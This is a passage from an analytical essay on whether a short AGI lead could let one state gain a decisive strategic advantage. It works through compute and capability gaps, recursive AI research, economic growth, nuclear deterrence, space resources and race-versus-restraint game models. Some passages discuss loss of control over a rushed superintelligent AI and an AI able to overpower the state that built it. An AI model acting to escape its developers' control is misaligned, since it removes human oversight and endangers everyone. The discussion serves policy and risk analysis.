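CNAS also divides the rivalry into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and finally both have it. A bid for dominance would have to succeed in the third phase. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives, and the third phase could then begin without either government knowing.

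### How far ahead are the leaders?

The best public evidence compares closed AI models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model had first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

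Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

None of these figures directly measures the gap between the United States and China. Raschka notes that companies in either country may have better models they have not released.

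METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, a model three months behind the best public model would have a horizon of about 15 hours.

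### What is a three-month lag worth?

If progress continues at its present speed, a three-month lag is a small and stable disadvantage. The follower's models can complete tasks a little more than half as long as the leader's can. The leader would have only three months to build and deploy a new kind of weapon before its rival's AI reached the leader's current level.

If progress accelerates, a three-month lead amounts to much more progress than it does today. The table converts each lag into the time the leader's extra progress would have taken at today's speed. It assumes that the follower also accelerates but reaches each level three or six months after the leader.

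| Speed of progress | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 3 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 1 year |
| 10 times as fast | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 100 times as fast | 25 years | 50 years |

However, acceleration doesn't give the leader more time to act. If progress slowed again, the follower would catch up three months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would need to use those three months to do something its rival could not later undo.

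The gap grows faster if only the leader accelerates. A state that starts three months ahead and doubles its speed for a year, while its rival's speed stays the same, ends the year 15 months ahead, measured at the old speed. But a follower that can copy the leader's work may close the gap even if both are accelerating.

### Does it take a sudden takeoff?

Early writing on decisive strategic advantage often pictured a "hard takeoff", in which one AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people, before anyone else can respond. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) challenged the idea that such an advantage requires a hard takeoff. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued for the claim in its title by analogy with history.

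Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. Many projects might advance together in such a world, without any sudden jump, but a lead of a few months could still equal decades of progress at the normal pace. In a 2025 discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong, he suggested that over the past century a lead of 20 to 40 years in military technology could have let a small country beat a large one. At 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead would amount to 50 years.

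The opposing view, which its supporters often attribute to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that other projects would be only slightly behind the leader and would buy or steal its technology, and that coalitions would form to balance its power. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo acknowledged that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and revised his overall view accordingly.

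The historical analogy also overlooks production. If the German army of 1939 had fought in 1910, it would soon have run short of fuel and parts that only the industry and trade of 1939 could supply. A state with designs 50 years ahead of its rival's would still have to build the weapons, and factories may not speed up as much as research does. Meanwhile, a coalition could pool its money, factories and armies, although this would do less to close a gap in knowledge.

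So a soft takeoff could still give the leader a decisive advantage, depending on what the leader can do with its head start. Writers have proposed several ways this could happen.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, a small lead could widen. An outside assessment published in November 2026 suggests that AI has begun helping to build better AI. METR studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic over about 11 weeks, interviewed its staff, and found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

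METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates its size in three steps:

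1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double the total, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With computing power unchanged, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
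3. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, warns that if this process compounds, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

By the same formula, ten times the labour makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, and a rival might keep up by using ten times the computing power, which gives the same boost. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo began to describe how Israel could win with a six-month lead and 5 per cent of the world's computing power, but he dropped the example because the United States had more than ten times as much and would probably catch up quickly.

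Evidence from Google DeepMind on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. If several labs are speeding up at once, the leader gains less than it would if it alone were speeding up.

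Models' weak research judgement may also hold the process back. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Forecasters have recently come to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

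If they are right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal on this route. But the leader would still only have better AI and would need another route to turn it into dominance.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced nearly all of the world's economic output. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

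When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth may then speed up as an economy gets larger. However, most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

In Davidson's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of the world economy and neither trade with nor copy each other.

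| Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc's output has to grow a hundredfold before its share reaches 98 per cent. That would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, or about seven months at one doubling a month. Davidson estimates that machines and factories would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he thinks they could double much faster later.

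Trade makes a side's starting share of world output important. The United States produces about 25 per cent, so if all other countries traded with one another, their bloc of 75 per cent would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70 per cent, based on a comparison with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

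The leader would also need to keep some foreign suppliers on its side or manage without them. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. Davidson points out in the LessWrong discussion that ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the country in second place.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and much of the new industry would therefore develop there. To stop this, a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance of democracies against authoritarian states or by a small group that had seized power.

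Kokotajlo disagrees. He argues that people learn from a rival's products at human speed, so an economy growing 100 times faster would make each product obsolete before anyone finished copying it. Spying would also become harder once AI systems rather than people held the important secrets.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about the followers' AI. Davidson imagined that followers could use AI nearly as good as the leader's to copy its inventions, while Kokotajlo imagined one country with superintelligence and the rest months behind. Davidson accepted that a six-month gap during very fast progress might be too large to overcome. But he thought AI software progress would slow before the new industry had finished growing, giving the followers time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap.

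Some historical evidence supports the slower view. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Ding (2021) emphasises how widely a country adopts technologies with many uses, and argues against the usual explanation that countries rise by dominating innovation in new industries. If AI follows this pattern, being first to a better model matters less than using it throughout the economy, which takes much longer than three months. AI that could retrain staff and redesign factories might shorten that process, but nobody has yet seen it do so across a whole economy.

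### Weapons that defeat nuclear retaliation

In response to Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that economic size alone does not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either because each could respond to an extreme threat with a nuclear attack.

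A decisive strategic advantage would therefore require removing the rival's "second strike", its ability to retaliate after being attacked. AI might help locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or intercept missiles in flight. In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani argue that it would remain extremely hard for a state to be nearly certain that a first strike would succeed, because it can't test one on the real target.

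They also argue that a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Destroying 95 per cent of 200 warheads would leave ten, enough to devastate ten cities. If a state had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, its chance of destroying them all would be only 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

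Davidson accepted that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence, but replied that an enormous economic lead would also bring an enormous technological lead, which would probably overcome a second strike eventually. That may be true of a country with 90 per cent of world output. It is much less plausible for a country three months ahead at today's speed, which would have to develop sensors and interceptors, build them in large numbers and install them without alarming its rival. Even a large technological lead might come too late if the rival noticed the threat and added weapons or attacked first.

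### Cyber operations

Software spreads faster than hardware, so a cyberattack might need the shortest lead of any route. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it perhaps the most plausible way to disable a nuclear response. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive any bomb, but its occupants still depend on digital networks to send orders to their forces. But the attack would have to work the first time, against systems the attacker could not practise on, and keep working until the victim had no way to respond.

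A leader could choose an easier target and sabotage its rival's AI projects. Kokotajlo expects a group with superintelligence to look for ways to slow down anyone six months behind, using weapons or political manoeuvres. Davidson said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might be able to delay everyone else for years. If sabotage could extend a lead from months to years, the leader would have time to expand its industry and develop new weapons.

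Cyberattacks have limits too. A company can keep vital data on machines with no internet connection, and some knowledge exists only in its employees' heads. A victim that discovered an attack could repair its systems or retaliate by other means. A gap of six to seven months in public cyber models is relevant, but it doesn't show that the leader could disable a government's best-defended networks.

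### How followers would respond

All these routes depend on rivals letting the leader use its advantage. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that the case for winning the AI race rarely includes an explanation of how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming lead. Arguments for winning the race also tend to leave out manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances, which would help a follower resist.

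CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and conduct an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing it. Chinese planners could reason the same way. Such measures would make dominance harder to win, though an attempt to stop a rival could start a war.

Governments may also act on a mistaken belief that AI will give one side a decisive advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever developed it first favoured more aggressive action.

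### Winning once and staying on top

Even a successful bid might bring only temporary dominance, which greatly affects whether the bid is worth making. In the earlier game, each side gets 3 points a round while both cooperate, a dominant side gets 10, and both sides get 1 after an agreement collapses. Suppose dominance has a fixed chance of ending each round, after which the winner also gets 1. For a state with a discount factor of 0.99, cheating becomes worthwhile at the following chances of success.

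| Average length of dominance | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Forever | 22% |
| 1,000 rounds | 24% |
| 100 rounds | 44% |
| 20 rounds | Even certain success is not enough |

Dominance can tempt a patient state only if it would last for a large part of the future the state cares about, but it need not last forever.

A technological lead may not last. Davidson notes that a country that reached the limits of technology would stop pulling ahead, and its rivals would then catch up. The leading country might make its lead permanent by claiming most of the resources of space before its rivals did. Otherwise, it would have to police them to keep them from developing advanced AI or rebuilding their forces. The United States would also have had to police its rivals after a preventive war in the 1940s. Capable AI could make such surveillance much cheaper, and the leading country would not need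 thousands of human inspectors to cooperate.

AI could also protect a ruling group from its own population. Governments have always depended on officials, soldiers and workers who might refuse to obey. Davidson suggests that a small group with obedient AI systems could automate the government and much of the economy, which would remove that check. But the group could lose its position if it lost control of the AI.

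A winning coalition might break up. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Nothing in the growth model then stops 26 of the winners from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. A shared ideology could hold the coalition together, as could AI that made its members' promises to one another binding. A single national government could also prevent its own territory from splitting.

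Finally, the winner could change its mind. Davidson doubts that many Americans would support making the whole world poorer so that their country could dominate other democracies, and a later government might give up an advantage that an earlier one had won. But the winner's rivals would have no way to make this happen.

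## Does a larger prize, up to the resources of space, make cheating pay more?

A larger prize gives a state more reason to cheat if keeping the agreement means giving up the prize. If the rivals would share the prize under the agreement, its size hardly matters to a state that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and a state that values each additional gain less than the last has less reason to cheat as the prize grows. The difference matters because some writers think the prize could eventually include most of the stars that anything launched from Earth could reach.

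### How large might the prize be?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ people at a time, assuming about 10¹³ stars with 10 billion people around each. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling it loses the potential for about 100 trillion lives.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) later estimated in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are reachable. Over the remaining life of the universe, these stars could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or around 10⁵⁸ digital minds.

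Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might claim so much:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They turn the material into solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. Each batch takes five years and provides power for a larger one, so Mercury is gone after 31 years.
2. The collectors, which together form a "Dyson swarm", power the launch of probes towards every galaxy within reach.
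3. Each probe slows down on arrival, copies itself from local material and sends the copies to the surrounding stars.

If the part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, even the most energy-intensive version of the launch takes only about six hours of the Sun's output. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion.

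These figures describe what known physics seems to allow, and some of them would change a lot under different assumptions. With a 500-ton replicator, the launch would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 750 to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If space contained ten times as much coarse dust, it would be hard for probes to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

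### Would an early lead decide who gets it?

The case for an early lead is strongest within the solar system. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that seized such resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. In the Mercury calculation, most of the planet is mined in the last four of the 31 years, so a rival that started the same project four years later might find little left.

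A post on the EA Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, argues that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm would have a good chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AGI had already given someone that advantage. Davidson, whose growth model appeared earlier, doubted in the comments that space would add much. He guessed that an economy could grow by so many orders of magnitude on Earth that one side would be dominant before it left. Another doubt was whether anything specific to space favours the first to arrive. The post's author replied that a leader might shut its rivals out of space, or reach resources first and defend them, but was unsure about the second idea.

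A short lead matters much less for reaching other galaxies. The significant first-mover advantage that Armstrong and Sandberg describe goes to civilisations that arise long before others, whereas rival states on Earth might be only months apart. A faster probe can also overtake one launched earlier. Reaching a galaxy 10 million light years away takes 20 million years at half the speed of light and 12.5 million years at 80 per cent of it, so a rival with the faster probe could launch 7 million years later and still arrive first.

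The leader could therefore secure distant galaxies only by stopping its rivals from launching anything, which would require control of the solar system. It might try this out of fear. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that even a group with no use for the universe's resources might send "police probes" everywhere to stop others from using them against it. If others reason the same way, each has a motive to act first.

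### The prize, the share and the penalty

A very patient state breaks even on cheating if its chance of success is (R − F)/(W − F), where R is the payoff from the agreement, W the payoff from winning and F the payoff after a failed bid. Suppose the state considers twice as many resources twice as good. The winner gets N units, and a state that cheats and fails gets 1.

If the agreement forgoes the prize and yields 3 units, the break-even chance is

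2/(N − 1).

This is 22 per cent when N is 10, as before. When N is a million, it is one in 500,000. When N is 10²², it is one in 5 × 10²¹, which is less likely than winning a one-in-14-million lottery three times in a row. A state that valued resources this way would break the agreement for almost any chance of success.

If the agreement shares the prize equally, the break-even chance is

(N/2 − 1)/(N − 1).

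This is 44 per cent when N is 10 and almost exactly 50 per cent when N is a million or more. Winning and sharing both become more valuable as the prize grows, so its size cancels out.

The break-even chance of success still depends on the penalty for failure and on how the agreement divides the prize. If the agreement divides it equally and a failed cheat still gets a third, the break-even chance falls to one quarter, because the cheat gains half of the prize by succeeding and loses only a sixth by failing. A state that would get 20 per cent of the prize under the agreement, and almost nothing after a failed bid, has a break-even chance of about 20 per cent.

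Few people value resources in proportion to their quantity. With logarithmic value, each doubling of resources adds the same value, so going from 1 unit to 2 is as good as going from 1 million to 2 million. The break-even chance is then ln 3/ln N if the agreement forgoes the prize. With bounded value, resources add nothing beyond some limit, which is 100 units in the table.

| How the state values resources | Prize, N | Agreement forgoes the prize | Equal shares, failed cheat gets 1 | Equal shares, failed cheat gets N/3 |
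|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 million | 0.0002% | 50% | 25% |
| In proportion | 10²² | Almost 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Logarithmically | 1 million | 8% | 95% | 37% |
| Logarithmically | 10²² | 2% | 99% | 37% |
| Up to 100 units only | Either | 2% | Cheating gains nothing | Cheating gains nothing |

If value grows with the logarithm of the prize, the prize's size matters less than whether the agreement shares or forgoes it. Raising the prize from a million to 10²² lowers the chance of success at which cheating breaks even only from 8 to 2 per cent if the agreement forgoes the prize, and raises that chance if the agreement shares it.

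These results can change if a state places even a small fixed value on each unit of resources. Suppose it values resources logarithmically but also gets a billionth of a point from every unit. With a prize of a million units, that adds a thousandth of a point, too little to matter. With a prize of 10²², it adds 10 trillion points, compared with about 51 from the logarithmic part. The state then acts almost as if it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, and its break-even chance under equal sharing falls from 99 per cent to 50.

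### Who values resources in which way?

A government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its citizens has largely bounded aims. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would give everyone alive $40,000 a year. That growth amounts to about six doublings and would not require resources from other stars.

The same seems true of most people's desire for power. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that a state will rarely risk all its territory to gain another tenth. An AI system pursuing its own goals might not be so cautious.

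Leaders may want more than their states do. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that even selfish desires need not have a limit. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Others might want more monuments than a rival has, and no quantity of resources can satisfy two people who both want the most.

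Ideological goals can be just as hard to satisfy. A movement that wants as many worshippers as possible, or as many societies as possible run on its principles, would always gain from controlling another planet.

Impartial altruists may also value resources in proportion to their quantity. Total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, think twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. They would therefore see a permanent ban on settling space as an enormous loss, but not a pause. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Impartial altruists also don't mind who owns a galaxy, as long as the owner uses it well.

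Moorhouse and MacAskill think that values on this cosmic scale are very unusual today. They could become more common, because once people have satisfied their other wants, they tend to spend what remains on the wants that are hardest to satisfy fully. The example of the billionth of a point follows the same pattern, so a state's modest aims today may not predict what it would want once the prize came within reach.

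### Does abundance make sharing cheap?

If most wants are easy to satisfy, a vast prize should be easy to share. Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, and he and his colleagues later developed it with the example of a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life. It might matter little whether such a state gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something, so a state with only a slight concern for other people would give enough.

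Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to groups with different values. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the millions or billions of other galaxies it could reach, each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of a bargain between the United States and China. Without a deal, one country is sure to win a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. If both value resources logarithmically and each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal division would give each 5,000.

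The next table shows the smallest share of the 10,000 units that each side would accept as the odds become less even. With proportional values, that share equals the side's chance of winning.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum, logarithmic | Follower's minimum, logarithmic | Leader's minimum, proportional | Follower's minimum, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
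| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

If each side values resources logarithmically, both would accept an equal split as long as the leader's chance of winning is no more than about 92 per cent. If value is proportional to resources, the smallest shares the two sides would accept always add up to the whole prize, so all they gain from a deal is whatever a race or war would have destroyed.

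Forethought also argues that rivals should make such a bargain early. As they learn who is ahead, the gains from sharing shrink on average, though the odds will sometimes move closer to even for a while. The side that is behind could offer the leader a larger share to settle immediately, and both would do better than if they waited.

### Why rivals might still refuse to share

An early bargain has a commitment problem, as Forethought acknowledges, because a side that pulls far enough ahead will have reason to break its promise. In the example above, a state with logarithmic values would be tempted to abandon an equal division once its chance of success passed 92 per cent, and a state with proportional values once it passed 50 per cent. If both sides foresee this, a promised half is worth less than a guaranteed half from the start.

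The argument from abundance shows that the winner would give up little by keeping the promise, but not that the winner would keep it. Billionaires' giving today is only modestly encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year without using up their wealth, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Six per cent of a galaxy would be extremely generous by today's standards, but the recipient would still depend on the winner's goodwill.

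Some rivals also care about what happens to the whole prize. A state might hate its rival's way of life so much that each unit the rival used cancelled out the value of one of its own, making an equal division worth nothing to it. Even a tiny chance of success would then justify a bid if failure left the prize unused, but the break-even chance would return to one half if failure gave the rival everything.

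Even without hatred, groups whose values are proportional may have little to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest one solution, which is to pursue projects that serve both sets of values at once, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But two faiths that want the universe to worship different gods can't compromise this way, even though they agree with each other on more than either does with an environmentalist. A group could also extort a larger share by threatening to create things its rival finds appalling. For anyone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness, the harm from carrying out a few such threats could outweigh most of the good in a shared future.

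Finally, a state may fear that losing would leave it much worse off than a small share would. If value is logarithmic in resources, a fall from 3 units to 0.001 loses as much value as a rise from 3 to 9,000 gains. A state that is indifferent to distant galaxies may therefore race to avoid being at the mercy of a rival that controls them.

A modest guarantee to the loser could reduce that fear. Suppose the prize is a million units and the loser would get 1,000 of them instead of 1. On a logarithmic scale, 1,000 is halfway between 1 and a million. If the guarantee also covered a side that had cheated and failed, the chance of success at which cheating matches equal sharing would fall only from 95 to 90 per cent. A guarantee of a third would lower it to 37 per cent. For rivals who value each extra unit less than the last, a small guarantee gives a lot of reassurance without making cheating much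 more attractive, provided that the loser believes in it.

### Do governments act on stakes like these?

The calculations so far assume very patient states, but ordinary impatience quickly shrinks the value of a distant prize. For a government that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, 10²² units that arrive 5,000 years from now are worth about 1 unit today. At 5 per cent a year, the same is true of 10²² units that arrive in about 1,000 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so other galaxies are worth practically nothing at either rate.

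The solar system's resources, by contrast, could tempt even a government that doesn't care about the next million years, and a rival's attempt to get them could alarm it. If a Dyson swarm took 31 years to build and multiplied the available energy a billionfold, a government that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year and valued energy in proportion to its quantity would still count it as more than 200 million times today's supply.

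Discounting also makes a long pause less valuable, and to a state that discounts heavily it is worth little more than giving up the prize. Suppose an agreement postpones the prize for 50 years and then shares it equally, while a successful cheat would get all of it immediately and a failed one would get almost nothing. If the value of the prize is proportional to the share received, cheating breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success for a state that doesn't discount, about 30 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, and about 4 per cent at 5 per cent.

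More leaders might become patient. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who expect new technology to let them have extremely long lives could care about benefits in the far future, since they might live to enjoy them. A more stable political order would have a similar effect, because decisions made now would be more likely to shape the future.

There is little sign yet that governments base their decisions on stakes this large. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring, but that is a warning about the future. The American debate over preventive war in the 1940s was about the next few years and decades. Over that period, a government considering a bid for dominance has more reason to think about what a rival could do to its citizens than about the resources it might gain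 in space.

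## Does a shared risk of disaster make restraint self-enforcing?

A shared risk of disaster can make restraint self-enforcing if each side believes that holding back will make disaster less likely. A state that expects its rival to race anyway may face much the same danger whatever it does, and then it has reason to try to win.

In the earlier calculations, a state that won permanent dominance could enjoy it. But a rushed project might produce an AI that its developers could not control, which could be as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

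Suppose a very patient state gets 3 points a round under an agreement, W if it wins dominance and 1 if its bid fails, and the bid has an even chance of success. Any bid also has a chance d of causing a disaster, after which everyone gets −D points a round. If V is the average later payoff from cheating when no disaster happens, cheating stops paying once d reaches

d* = (V − 3)/(V + D).

| Value of dominance, W | Disaster leaves everyone with 0 | Disaster leaves everyone with −100 |
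|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 94% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 83% |

A disaster of fixed size therefore deters less as the prize grows. It deters more if the rivals would share the prize under the agreement, because disaster would destroy their shares too. If a state values resources in proportion to their quantity and would get nothing after a failed bid, a 15 per cent risk of disaster raises the chance of winning at which cheating breaks even with equal sharing from 50 to 59 per cent. If the risk is above 50 per cent, cheating is worse for that state than sharing equally, even when the bid is otherwise certain to succeed.

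These figures apply to a state that is certain its rival will comply. They show when the risk of disaster outweighs greed, but a state may also race out of fear that its rival will.

### Why winning might be dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the race itself extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

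- **Attack.** A rival that saw the project nearing success would have reason to attack it. A state could avoid this only if its rival did not understand the stakes, could not see the project or expected to win the race itself. The first possibility removes the reason for racing, and the second is unlikely for such a large project. The third implies a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.
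- **Loss of control.** An AI that could overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in command of such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. A country that raced to protect liberal democracy might lose it by winning.

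They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. The paper's table mistakenly swaps the other two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs corrected, a state gets 0 if it holds back alone and 2 if it races alone. Holding back is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back too.

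From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is achievable even if verification is far from perfect. But another example in the same paper shows how restraint can fail. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

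The two examples differ because the first assumes that a race is nearly always ruinous, while the second assumes a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Whether imperfect verification is good enough depends on which assumption is closer to what governments believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

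Katzke and Futerman also assume that states seek security rather than dominance. A government that wanted to dominate others, or to claim the resources of space, would have a reason to cheat even if it trusted its rival completely. The third danger, concentration of power, might not deter its leaders either, since they could be the ones who gain that power.

### Does holding back make disaster less likely?

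*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of this problem. In the model, each team chooses once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Greater hostility between teams makes disaster more likely, and knowing more about one another's progress can too. Later models differ on how much one side's caution helps when the other side is reckless.

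In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, it does not help at all. A country that accelerates alone gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where A and B are the payoffs from reaching AGI first and second, and x is the slower country's chance of coming first. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost c on both. In a single decision, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than this gain. If c is larger, mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

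In the earlier example of this model, the gain is 25 points. If a country's rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, and holding back loses it another 25 points. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large c is. A larger c does make a country willing to hold back when it thinks its rival is more likely to accelerate. It will hold back as long as it puts that chance below 1 − 25/c, which is 17 per cent when c is 30 and 75 per cent when c is 100.

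When play is repeated, a smaller shared loss is enough to sustain restraint. In the same example, with a 50 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, cheating was worth 12.5 points more than restraint, so any shared loss above 12.5 points makes restraint the better choice. In a single decision, the loss would have to exceed 25 points.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models caution as more useful. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster only if the racing state wins. A cautious state can still win and prevent the disaster, so holding back reduces the danger even when the rival races. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which small differences in ability matter a good deal. A cost of 1 equals the value of winning safely.

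| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when disaster costs more than | Pauses even if its rival races, when disaster costs more than |
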